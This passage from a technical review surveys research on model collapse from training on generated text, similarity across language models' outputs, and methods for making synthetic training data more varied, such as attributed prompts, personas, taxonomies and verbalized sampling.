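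A larger dataset doesn't help here, because the calculation already assumes a sample large enough that chance doesn't matter. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes the same mechanism, in which a low temperature or a small top-p removes rare content from the generated text that becomes the next training set. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that bias in the fitted model also accelerates collapse, so preventing it requires datasets to grow faster from one generation to the next.

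### Early experiments with language models

In one of the first demonstrations, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They then divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. This produced a dataset as large as the original, and they trained the next model on it.

The original fine-tuning had reduced the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 115 to 34. Later generations that trained only on generated text lost 20 to 28 points of this improvement but still learned part of the task. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, the loss was minor.

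Later generations produced more sequences to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also more that it would never have generated. For example, a prompt about medieval church towers led the ninth generation to list jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Collapse can therefore produce new errors as well as blander text. Penalising repetition didn't help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

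This experiment combines both kinds of loss. Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so favours typical text much more than ordinary sampling does. The effect may differ in size for developers who sample at a temperature of 1.

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, looked at variety instead of accuracy. They used three tasks: summarising news, completing the abstracts of research papers and writing stories from short prompts. For each task they trained six models in sequence, each starting from a fresh copy of OPT-350M. The first learned from human text, and each of the others learned only from its predecessor's output.

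The table gives separate measurements of vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning for human text, the first model's output and the sixth model's output. Vocabulary is the percentage of three-word sequences that are distinct. The other two columns show the average distance between texts, based on grammatical trees for structure and on embeddings for meaning.

| Task | Vocabulary | Sentence structure | Meaning |
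|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1 → 68.5 → 49.2 | 3.17 → 1.65 → 0.82 | 46.6 → 47.2 → 46.6 |
| Abstracts | 75.0 → 48.3 → 29.5 | 4.52 → 3.80 → 4.10 | 40.4 → 39.4 → 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6 → 44.2 → 38.6 | 4.84 → 4.23 → 1.96 | 43.7 → 41.4 → 42.5 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that diversity declines fastest in creative tasks. This is true of sentence structure, which lost more than half its variety between the first and sixth story models, but not of vocabulary. Most of the drop in vocabulary diversity for stories came in the first model, which had trained only on human text, and later generations reduced it much less than they did for news or abstracts.

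Diversity of meaning hardly changed, but the experiment was unlikely to detect a change. Each text had its own human-written prompt, which fixed much of its subject. The experiment also measured diversity by the average distance between pairs of embeddings, a type of measure that Su and colleagues advise against. Diversity could fall far more if the models also chose their subjects.

In one of two variations on the story task, Guo and colleagues gave each generation a new batch of human stories equal to 10% of the original dataset, which barely slowed the decline. Shumailov and colleagues found a benefit from a similar amount of old data, but the difference may be due to what each study measured. Shumailov and colleagues measured how well the models predicted human text, while Guo and colleagues measured how varied the models' own output was. Guo and colleagues sampled the stories at a temperature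 of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, so a model could learn rare phrases from the new stories and still seldom write them.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They trained sequences of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. In one version, each generated dataset replaced the previous one, while in the other it was added to the original stories and all earlier generated ones.

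With replacement, the models' loss on the test stories rose from generation to generation, and faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell. The accumulated datasets were larger, so the researchers also tried replacing the data with ever larger sets of purely generated stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so both the amount of data and the presence of the original data mattered.

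They also proved a bound for linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to the previous model's noisy predictions. Let E be the error of the first model. After t generations the expected error is

replacement: E × t

accumulation: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/t²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original if new data replaces the old, but only 1.63 times if the data accumulates. Accumulation limits the error because the newest batch is only 1/t of the data in generation t, and squaring the error turns this into 1/t².

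The same squares appear in the complaint example. If the developer keeps every earlier batch, the second batch reduces expected diversity by a factor of 1 − 1/(4n), the third by 1 − 1/(9n), and so on. With 1,000 complaints per batch, the total loss is about 0.06% however many generations follow, compared with 0.1% in every generation when each batch replaces the last. The rare subjects also can't disappear, because the original complaints are still in the dataset.

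This is a strong argument that collapse isn't inevitable, but some content can be lost even when error is bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models to generate faces, and the error of those models kept rising slowly under accumulation. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared. The researchers evaluated the language models by loss, which may not reveal that rare content is missing. Their "real" text, TinyStories, was itself written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

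### Does the proportion of generated data matter?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reply that mixing in real data doesn't solve the problem if the share of generated data stays the same as the dataset grows. They also analysed linear regression, but in a single round of training on a mixture. In the simplest case, with plenty of data, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

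Here n is the number of examples, d the number of input features, σ² the noise in the labels and p the share of the data that is generated. c² measures how far the generated labels differ from the real relationship. More data reduces the first term but not the second, so the error stops falling at p²c². By this definition, a model has collapsed when extra data no longer helps, even if the model never gets worse.

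This is how as little as 1% generated data can cause "strong" collapse, but the effect can be small. If σ² and c² are both 1 and 10% of the data is generated, the floor is 0.01, and the first term falls to that level at 100 examples per feature. With 1% generated data, the floor is 0.0001, and the first term doesn't fall that low until there are 10,000 examples per feature. Better generated data lowers the floor further.

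Dohmatob and colleagues tested a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on children's stories with varying shares of generated text. Moderate shares slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers extrapolate that this improvement will eventually plateau. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* presents its successful mixtures with rephrased web pages as counterevidence.

The two mathematical results are compatible. When data accumulates across generations, the error stays within a fixed multiple of the first model's error. When a constant share of the data is flawed, the error stops falling before it reaches the level possible with real data alone. The first result can reassure a developer who wants to avoid disaster, but anyone hoping to keep improving the model has to consider the second.

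### Can one real example prevent collapse?

Hardly any real data seems to be needed to prevent collapse in some simple statistical models. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), a preprint of a paper published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026, studied exponential families, a broad class of such models that includes the normal and Poisson distributions. It proved that these models collapse if each generation is fitted only to the previous generation's output by maximum likelihood, the standard method, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. Adding one example from the real distribution in every generation can prevent this, however large the generated dataset is.

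The complaint example helps to explain why. Suppose the developer discards the old data but adds m new real complaints to about n generated ones in each generation. Chance still removes D/n of the diversity. If D₀ is the diversity of real complaints, the new ones restore 2m(D₀ − D)/n on average, because either member of a random pair may be real. The loss and the gain balance when

D = D₀ × 2m/(2m + 1)

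Including one real complaint per generation keeps two thirds of the original diversity in the long run, and including ten keeps 95%, regardless of the size of the dataset.

However, this doesn't protect the rare subjects. With one real complaint per generation, only about one of the 100 rare subjects would be in a dataset of 1,000 at any given time. Others would occasionally return and usually disappear again. Preventing collapse in this sense only keeps the data from shrinking permanently to a single subject, and a developer needs much more than that.

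The guarantee also depends on the model. Jangjoo and colleagues say that the effect of outside data depends on the model and on where the data comes from, although King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) says that one data point could be enough "in all cases". They add that large neural networks have far more parameters than the classical theory assumes, and they treat their result as a starting point for studying such networks.

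Other theoretical results require more real data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) shows that repeated training stays within a fixed distance of a stable point if the ratio of human to generated data exceeds a threshold. These conditions differ because the theories are based on different models and have different guarantees, so a developer can't use any of them to determine a safe percentage.

### Filtering can remove what is rare

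Filtering generated data to stop errors from accumulating can speed up the loss of variety. In the other variation on their story experiment, Guo and colleagues discarded the 20% of sentences that a classifier rated least acceptable as English. Variety in vocabulary and sentence structure then fell considerably faster. The researchers suggest that quality filters select for common, less inventive text.

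Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, analysed what happens when the filter compares generated data with an incomplete reference. A hospital that treats few children, for example, might reject realistic records of children because they don't resemble its own. In their mathematical model, the data follows a normal distribution, all earlier data is kept, and each round adds only the generated examples closest to a target. They prove that the average moves to the target and the variance shrinks to zero. The original data remains in the set, but its share keeps shrinking, so keeping it no longer prevents collapse.

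The variance falls roughly as t^(−ψ) after t rounds, where ψ depends on the filter, so the decline is rapid at first and then slows. If ψ were 0.5, a hundred times as many rounds would reduce the variance to a tenth.

The experiments used images. Ten parties each held a skewed part of the real data. In each round, a model generated four times as many images as it needed. The table shows recall, the share of real images that the generated ones covered, after ten rounds on three image collections.

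| How the images were chosen | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Close to the average of a local reference | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Matching the spread of a local reference | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Using references from all parties | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Filtering with a local reference reduced coverage only on CIFAR-10. On the other two datasets it did better than choosing at random, so the experiments don't show that a biased filter is always worse than none. A broader reference helped much more consistently. Qiao and colleagues achieved this benefit with a method that lets the parties compare distributions without exchanging raw data.

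### Rare findings in clinical text

Rare content matters a great deal in medicine. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models (GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B) on 216,307 radiology reports, 790 general clinical notes and 1,000 notes on glaucoma patients. They then trained four more generations, each starting from the original base model and using only the previous generation's output as training data.

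By the fourth generation, the sampled radiology reports no longer included masses, nodules or fractures, while common findings such as pneumonia remained. Their vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. In the general clinical notes, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 to 222. The final model's perplexity on real notes was 787, compared with 17 for the first model. The share of cases in which a model gave false reassurance tripled to 40%.

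The glaucoma notes show why a developer shouldn't rely on vocabulary size. Their vocabulary more than tripled, from 11,195 words to 37,456, but most of the new words were irrelevant. Terms that distinguish the types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent.

Generating more data didn't prevent the decline. A larger sample should have helped if chance were the main cause, so the result suggests bias or accumulated errors instead. Mixing real records with generated ones and filtering for quality did preserve diversity. Unlike in the story experiment, the filter was used together with real records, which could supply the rare findings that the generated text lacked.

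### How realistic is the laboratory version?

Most of these experiments simulate a worst case, in which a small model trains on its own output, or a predecessor's, with little or no human text and often with settings that favour typical wording. Commercial developers do few of these things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, which looks more like adding to old data than replacing it. Developers also generate text with models other than the one they are training, and much of that text rephrases real pages. Each of these practices should slow the loss of diversity, and the continued improvement of commercial models is hard to reconcile with the severe collapse seen in the laboratory.

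Rare content may still be slowly disappearing. The generators often come from a few companies, and their output passes through similar filters. Generated text also enters training sets unnoticed. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026), an article on a website critical of AI, cites a Pew finding that over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI authorship. That figure doesn't measure how much of this text remains after developers filter it. But if developers can't recognise generated pages, they can't be sure how much new human text they are adding. Gezici and Giannotti (2026), in *Learning by Surprise*, note that existing remedies for collapse depend on access to human-written text.

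The laboratory setting is closer to reality for an organisation that trains models on its own records. He and colleagues report that 31.5% of US hospitals in one survey already used generative AI in clinical work. If a model omits a subtle fracture and no doctor corrects the report, the omission becomes part of the hospital's data. Their experiment exaggerates how fast this happens, since a hospital would still have its older records and many notes written by doctors. But a hospital sees few cases of a rare condition, so fewer omissions would remove the condition from its training data altogether.

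## Is data from several models more varied?

A developer can make a dataset more varied by dividing the work among several generators if each has its own habits. Suppose one generator writes half of its sentence pairs about journalists and another writes half of its pairs about plumbers. In an equal mixture, each topic makes up about a quarter of the data. But if both generators write half of their pairs about journalists, half of the mixture is still about journalists.

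A topic's share of an equal mixture is the average of its shares in the separate datasets. Mixing can therefore add a topic that only one generator writes about, but the topic can't be more common in the mixture than in that generator's own output. The same applies to role swaps and other rare patterns.

Average similarity follows a similar rule. If K generators contribute equally to a large dataset, two randomly chosen texts come from the same generator with probability 1/K. Let w be the average similarity of two texts from the same generator and b the average for two texts from different generators. The average for the whole dataset is then

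w/K + b(1 − 1/K)

If b is lower than w, this falls as K grows, but never below b. The benefit of adding generators therefore depends on how similar different models are, and researchers disagree about how to measure that.

### Twenty-five models and the same 100 queries

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended queries that people had sent to chatbots, such as requests for ideas or short creative texts. They had each language model answer 100 of these queries, 50 times per query, and their main results cover 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between one model's answers to a query was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models.

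The researchers also picked out the 50 most similar answers to each query and counted the models that had written them. On average, the 50 answers came from about eight models, whereas all of them could have come from a single model if models repeated only themselves.

In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor involving time. They describe the answers as forming two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They warn that developers who train on the output of several models may overestimate how much variety this adds.

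### How similar are different ideas?

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. The original paper compared its results with pairs of answers to different queries, which have almost nothing in common. But two answers to the same query share a subject and much of their vocabulary even when they express different ideas.

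To measure this effect, Schaeffer and colleagues took answers shared by the original researchers and grouped them by idea. Claude Fable 5 read and sorted the answers to 15 queries, and a clustering algorithm sorted the answers to 50 queries by their embeddings.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different queries | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same query, different ideas according to Claude | 0.70 | 20% |
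| Same query, different clusters of embeddings | 0.72 | 32% |

In the original paper, 61% of pairs from the same model had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for different ideas, so some of the repetition within a model is real. The similarity figures are much weaker evidence that different models share the same ideas, because the averages between models start at 0.71, about what two different ideas would score.

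If all 25 models wrote alike, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of them. The observed count of eight models is closer to the count expected if each model repeated only itself.

The time metaphors are stronger evidence of shared habits, although they don't form two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 of them from 15 newer models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and many other images appeared in a few answers each. In the original researchers' data, from 43 models, 90.2% of answers used a river and 3.3% used weaving.

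Schaeffer and colleagues emphasise the long tail of less common metaphors because it suggests that a better prompt could bring them out. But a developer who hopes that other models will supply other metaphors is worse off with one dominant image than with two. The tail also came largely from five models that tended to list several options. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects that the researchers tested.

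The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* (October 2026) acknowledges that pairs of answers to different queries are not a matched baseline, but still describes the output of different models as strikingly similar.

### A comparison with people

Neither study compared the models with people answering the same queries. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so their answers might also be similar. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

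Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, provide a small human baseline for a different set of prompts. They used 390 prompts in 13 languages from a public dataset in which about three volunteers had answered each prompt. Twenty-three open models answered each prompt 50 times. Average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people.

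Putting the first two figures into the formula above shows what mixing could achieve on these prompts.

| Number of models | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.857 |
| 2 | 0.804 |
| 4 | 0.777 |
| 15 | 0.757 |
| Unlimited | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

An unlimited number of such models would close about half of the gap between one model and a group of people, and three quarters of that improvement would come from the first four. The calculation uses average similarity, which gives little information about rare topics.

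The human baseline has weaknesses too. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, and Davey and colleagues checked the effect of length only for answers from the same model. In Basque, answers from different people were more alike than answers from different models. Still, the overall result agrees with earlier work. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were more alike than people's.

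### Similar content in different words

Two models can make the same points in different words, and a single similarity score doesn't separate the two. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, therefore compared 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts with 25 separate measures. For each measure, they calculated

N = (R − B)/(R − W)

where W is the average distance between answers from the same model, B the average between models, and R the average for random pairs of answers from all prompts and models. N is 1 if switching models adds no variety beyond asking the same model again. It is 0 if different models' answers to one prompt are as far apart as random pairs.

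| Measure | N |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence match in meaning | 0.805 |
| Overlap in word sequences (BLEU) | 0.341 |
| Richness of vocabulary | 0.332 |
| Type of opening | 0.115 |
| Type of closing | 0.101 |

Answers from different models therefore shared much of their content but began and ended differently. The high value for embeddings depends partly on the choice of R, since most random pairs answer different prompts. Without R, the average distance was 0.101 between answers from the same model and 0.176 between answers from different models, so switching models did add some variety of meaning.

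Embeddings may also exaggerate how similar the content is. When eight annotators rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning, their ratings correlated more strongly with the sentence-by-sentence measure (0.61) than with the embedding measure (0.42).

The choice of measure also affects the trend over time. Qiu and colleagues compared models from five open families released in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The distance between models fell by 10% when measured with whole-answer embeddings but rose by 9.6% when measured by sentence matching. On most measures that changed significantly, individual models became more repetitive while different models grew further apart. If commercial models have followed the same path, relying on one generator loses more variety than it did in 2024, and mixing generators restores more of it. The cause is unclear because the models' sizes and designs also changed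 over those years.

Differences in style can help a downstream model, as when classifiers trained on more varied customer messages performed better. But if one generator writes all the entailments and another writes all the contradictions, the downstream model can learn to recognise each generator's style instead of comparing the sentences. Each generator should therefore write examples for every label.

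Data from different generators may contain the same clues to the labels. Proebsting and Poliak's hypothesis-only classifiers did far better than chance even on data from a generator they hadn't been trained on, so a mixture of Llama 2, Mistral 7b and GPT-4 data would still contain many of these clues.

### Fine-tuning on one source or four

Schaffelder and Gatt tested whether a model benefits from training on several sources. They started from Dolly, a set of about 15,000 requests with answers written by people, and replaced those answers with generated ones. In the single-source datasets, a Llama 3.1 model answered every request. In the multi-source datasets, Llama and three models from other developers each answered a quarter. The researchers repeated this with small, medium and large generators, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

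The table gives the fine-tuned models' perplexity on unseen human answers, where lower means better prediction. It also shows how much the wording varied across the models' own answers, measured as 100 minus the self-BLEU percentage.

| Training answers from | 8B model, perplexity | 8B model, variety | 70B model, perplexity | 70B model, variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.33 | 55.1 | 5.94 | 58.4 |
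| One small generator | 11.04 | 53.7 | 6.88 | 55.1 |
| Four small generators | 6.88 | 53.0 | 5.11 | 56.2 |
| One medium generator | not tested | not tested | 5.86 | 55.1 |
| Four medium generators | not tested | not tested | 4.42 | 58.9 |
| One large generator | not tested | not tested | 5.71 | 57.2 |
| Four large generators | not tested | not tested | 4.86 | 61.7 |
| People | 4.34 | 52.1 | 3.68 | 61.5 |

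Training on data from four sources gave a lower perplexity than training on data from one in every comparison, though human answers gave the lowest. With four sources, the larger model's wording varied more, by 1 to 4.5 points, but the smaller model's varied slightly less. These scores come from samples of only 100 answers. The variety of meaning in the models' output didn't differ significantly between any of the training sets.

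The number of sources may not explain the improvement. The single source was always a Llama model, and so was the model being trained. In two of the four single-source runs, the model was trained on its own answers. Most of the multi-source answers came from other model families, and these could teach a Llama model something new even if they all came from one model. Llama's answers also had the least varied wording in each size group. A fairer test would include datasets written entirely by Qwen or Gemma. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of source diversity from other effects of mixing different models' answers.

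The researchers also measured self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own writing when it acts as a judge. The fine-tuned models compared pairs of news summaries, some of which the original Llama models had written. The score is the average preference for Llama's summaries minus the average for the others, so zero means no bias. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 0.258 before fine-tuning, 0.193 after training on one source, 0.159 after training on four and −0.013 after training on human answers. For the larger model, training on four sources also reduced the bias slightly more than training on one. This could matter to a developer who uses the trained model to filter the next dataset.

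Mixing sources also had a drawback when the generators were medium or large. After training on data from four sources instead of one, the 70-billion-parameter model gave more harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. With small generators, it gave fewer harmful answers after training on four sources.

### Several models or better prompts

A developer could also keep one generator and vary the prompts. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this with using several models in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, by generating comments on about 7,500 YouTube videos. For each video, they used either one model or up to about 15 from a pool of 35. In half of the main settings, the prompt also specified an aspect, such as a technical comparison or a joke.

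Human comments were the most varied on every type of measure. For meaning and wording, specifying aspects in the prompts increased variety more than adding models did. One model with aspects produced more variety than many models without them, and about as much as many models with them. For tone, which included emotion, humour and sarcasm, many models without aspects came closest to the human variety, but their mix of tones was less like the human mix than the one produced with aspects. Changing only the sampling settings of a single model made no significant difference.

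Tripto and colleagues derived the aspects from real comments on the same videos, which gave the aspects an advantage. A developer who needs generated data may not have such comments. When a language model proposed the aspects for newer videos instead, the gap between human and generated comments stayed about the same, which suggests that real comments aren't essential.

The extra variety hardly affected training. Tripto and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise emotions and tested it on human comments. Its macro-F1 was 0.63 when trained on comments from one model and 0.62 on comments from several. With aspects, it was 0.64 in both cases, the same as when trained on human comments. Sorting comments into seven emotions may be too simple a task to show a benefit from variety, so this result doesn't rule one out for other tasks.

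Rewording a prompt can also reduce repetition, but it doesn't necessarily produce more ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from about 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase was not statistically significant. Asking for originality is therefore less effective than specifying what each example should cover.

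Varying the content of the prompts is the better first step for a developer with one good generator. It costs less than using many models, and in the only direct comparison it added more variety of meaning. Adding other models helps when the data also needs varied tone or wording. Tripto and colleagues found that the first few models added the most variety and that models from the same company resembled one another more than models from different companies did. A few generators from different companies should therefore provide most of the benefit. The variety of the generated comments still fell faster than that of human comments as the number per video grew, so a developer should measure variety on the full dataset rather than a small sample.

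## Which ways of generating data widen topics and phrasing?

A developer can widen a dataset by specifying what each example should contain, by asking for several examples at once, or by showing the generator what it has already written. The evidence is strongest for specifying the content, which has helped models trained on the data do better on human-written tests. Raising the temperature does much less. All of these methods can produce examples that are varied but wrong.

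### Attributed prompts

Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write examples for training classifiers that sort texts by topic. A simple prompt asked only for, say, a New York Times story about the federal budget. An attributed prompt also specified details such as the subtopic, location, style and length. The procedure has four steps:

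1. Ask the generator which attributes matter for the task, and choose among its suggestions by hand.
2. Ask for possible values of each attribute, and keep the good ones.
3. For each example, draw one value of each attribute at random.
4. Insert these values into a template and send it as the prompt.

For the news stories, ten subtopics per class, six continents, five styles and two lengths gave 600 combinations for each class.

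The table compares the two kinds of prompt on four tasks with 23 to 50 classes each. The accuracy figures are for a BERT classifier tested on real texts. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between pairs of training texts in the same class.

| Task | Accuracy, simple → attributed | Accuracy, real data | Similarity, simple → attributed | Similarity, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 75.5% → 81.3% | 83.8% | 0.57 → 0.47 | 0.36 |
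| Amazon reviews | 57.3% → 66.1% | 82.2% | 0.62 → 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Reddit posts | 53.5% → 63.3% | 84.2% | 0.82 → 0.47 | 0.26 |
| StackExchange questions | 42.9% → 49.0% | 67.6% | 0.80 → 0.38 | 0.20 |

Attributed prompts raised accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points, although real data still gave better results on every task. Because attributed prompts are longer, the cost of generating 1,000 news stories rose from $0.76 to $1.05. But a classifier trained on a small set of attributed examples did as well as one trained on the full set from simple prompts, and the small set cost 5% as much to generate.

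Yu and colleagues also tested whether the variety itself mattered. Fixing one attribute at a single value usually lowered accuracy. A fixed prompt that combined the best-performing value of each attribute did significantly worse than random combinations.

The attributes also corrected a geographical bias, perhaps too much. A classifier placed 68% of the stories from simple prompts in North America and 0.7% in Africa. Real New York Times stories are also mostly about North America, so part of this skew matches the real data. Prompts with attributes spread stories almost evenly over the continents, so some of their "federal budget" stories were about Germany, Mexico and Japan, while the real examples were about Detroit's debt and the US Postal Service. A developer who knows the real proportions could draw attribute values in those proportions.

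Adding attributes to the prompts barely widened the vocabulary. News stories generated with simple prompts contained 20,600 different words, compared with 21,400 for attributed prompts and 70,800 for real stories. Stories from different classes became more alike, perhaps because every class used the same lists of locations and styles. This raised the average similarity over the whole news dataset from 0.135 to 0.182, although stories within each class became more varied. A developer should therefore measure similarity within each class as well as overall.

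### Personas

A persona is a short description of a person whose point of view the generator should take. In *KaLM-Embedding-V2*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used personas to create some of the training data for a family of embedding models. They generated 550,000 examples with Qwen2-72B, based on 40,000 different instructions. When the generator wrote the instructions, its prompt included a random persona from Persona Hub, a public collection. They left personas out of the later step, in which the generator wrote the examples, to avoid conflicts with the role that the instruction required.

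The resulting models scored well for their size, but the main experiments tested changes to the training method and did not compare data with and without personas, so it is unknown how much the personas contributed.

*Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) describes a way to test whether detailed personas make generated text more varied. The generator answers the same prompts with a full persona, with a shortened one and with none. For instance, a full persona might be a PR manager who knows about press releases for influencers, shortened to "a PR manager". If the short version produces equally varied text, the developer can skip collecting detailed descriptions.

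Personas can also lower quality. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2026), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a plausible sentence from three to five given words, such as "bicycle", "ride" and "street". Training on persona-based data produced more varied sentences than training on human-written data (a Vendi Score of 23.8 versus 21.2), but GPT-4o rated fewer of them at least as good as a human reference sentence (20.8% versus 31.7%). An unusual narrator may be a poor fit for a task about everyday scenes, so this result might not apply to tasks such as writing customer complaints.

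### Taxonomies

Random attributes come from flat lists, which may omit whole areas of a subject. Simula, a system built by Davidson and colleagues, draws its attributes from taxonomies instead. Given a description such as "stories about cats", a model first proposes the main ways the examples can differ, such as the type of cat, the story format and the audience. It then expands each into a tree of narrower categories. At every branch, it makes several sets of suggestions, then merges, removes and adds categories in response to a second request. Simula's trees contained about three quarters of the categories in expert taxonomies, while trees written with a single prompt contained only about half.

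To write an example, Simula draws categories such as "house cat", "poem" and "travel enthusiast", one from each of several compatible trees. A model turns the combination into a specific request, like one for a haiku about a house cat's adventure, and the generator carries it out.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish global variety (how much of the subject the dataset covers) from local variety (how much examples of the same combination differ). If the trees allow 200 combinations, a dataset of 100 examples can cover at most half of them. A dataset of 800 can cover them all with four examples each, but those four might be nearly identical haikus. Simula therefore writes several requests for a combination at once and selects from them. When it needs many examples per combination, it writes the requests one after another and shows the model the earlier ones.

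Davidson and colleagues tested both kinds of variety by having Gemini 2.5 Flash generate up to 512,000 examples for each of five tasks, including school mathematics, law exams and computer security. They trained a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, on the data. A basic version of Simula sent only the broadest categories straight to the generator. Adding global variety alone didn't help on the law exams and was slightly worse on mathematics. With local variety alone, accuracy on one of the security tasks stopped improving as the dataset grew. Adding both improved accuracy on every task.

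The local version also made half of its requests more complex, so some of its benefit may come from the added difficulty. On mathematics, training on the most complex 40% of the examples gave accuracy about 10 percentage points higher than training on the least complex 40%, with 64,000 examples in each case.

The full system makes up to five times as many requests per example as the basic version. Davidson and colleagues argue that this is still economical, because training costs more than generation and a smaller, better dataset takes less training.

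### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling doesn't require the developer to plan the content. The developer asks the model for several responses, usually five, and a probability for each. The request can be for a random sample from all possible responses or only for unlikely ones, such as those with probabilities below 0.10. The developer then picks one at random, weighted by the stated probabilities, or keeps them all.

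Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the method, see it as a way around typicality bias. A model that favours typical answers gives the most familiar joke when asked for one joke about coffee, but when it is asked for a distribution of jokes, the typical answer is a varied list. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 listed US states with probabilities, and the average probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining corpus (KL divergence 0.12).

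In creative writing, the method produced texts 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in meaning as those produced by asking for one text at a time. It nearly tripled the diversity of poems from a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model after preference training, bringing it to about two thirds of the base model's level. Human judges also noticed the difference. The table shows their average ratings of pairs of texts, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar.

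| Task | One text per request | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Nearly all of the gain in variety for jokes came from asking for a list, which keeps the earlier answers in context as the model writes each new one. Asking for probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

Zhang and colleagues also used the method to generate training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote sets of 1,000 competition mathematics questions using different prompts, and Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on each set. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

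| How the generator wrote the questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.8% |
| One question per request | 30.6% |
| Lists of five | 34.3% |
| Lists of five with probabilities | 36.1% |
| The same, continued in one conversation | 37.5% |

Training on questions written one at a time made the models worse on average than no training. Asking for a list of five questions fixed this, and asking for probabilities as well improved accuracy further. As with Simula, variety may not be the only reason for the gains, because unusual questions may also be harder, and the models may learn more from them.

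The method needs few requests, since 200 can produce 1,000 questions. Response quality falls if the list is too long, and smaller models lost more quality than larger ones even with lists of five. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

### Memory and duplicate filters

Separate lists can still repeat one another. To prevent this, Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, show the generator a record of its earlier ideas. Their system generates ideas in batches of five and repeats these steps for each batch:

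1. It shows the generator the ten most recent ideas, five ideas from overrepresented areas, and the number of ideas in each category.
2. It adds one of four instructions in turn: fill the smallest categories, reverse an assumption behind recent ideas, borrow from another industry, or meet an extreme constraint such as costing nothing.
3. The generator estimates how likely another model would be to have each idea, and the system discards ideas with a probability of 0.10 or more.
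4. The system discards any idea whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.85 to that of a stored idea, and stores the rest.

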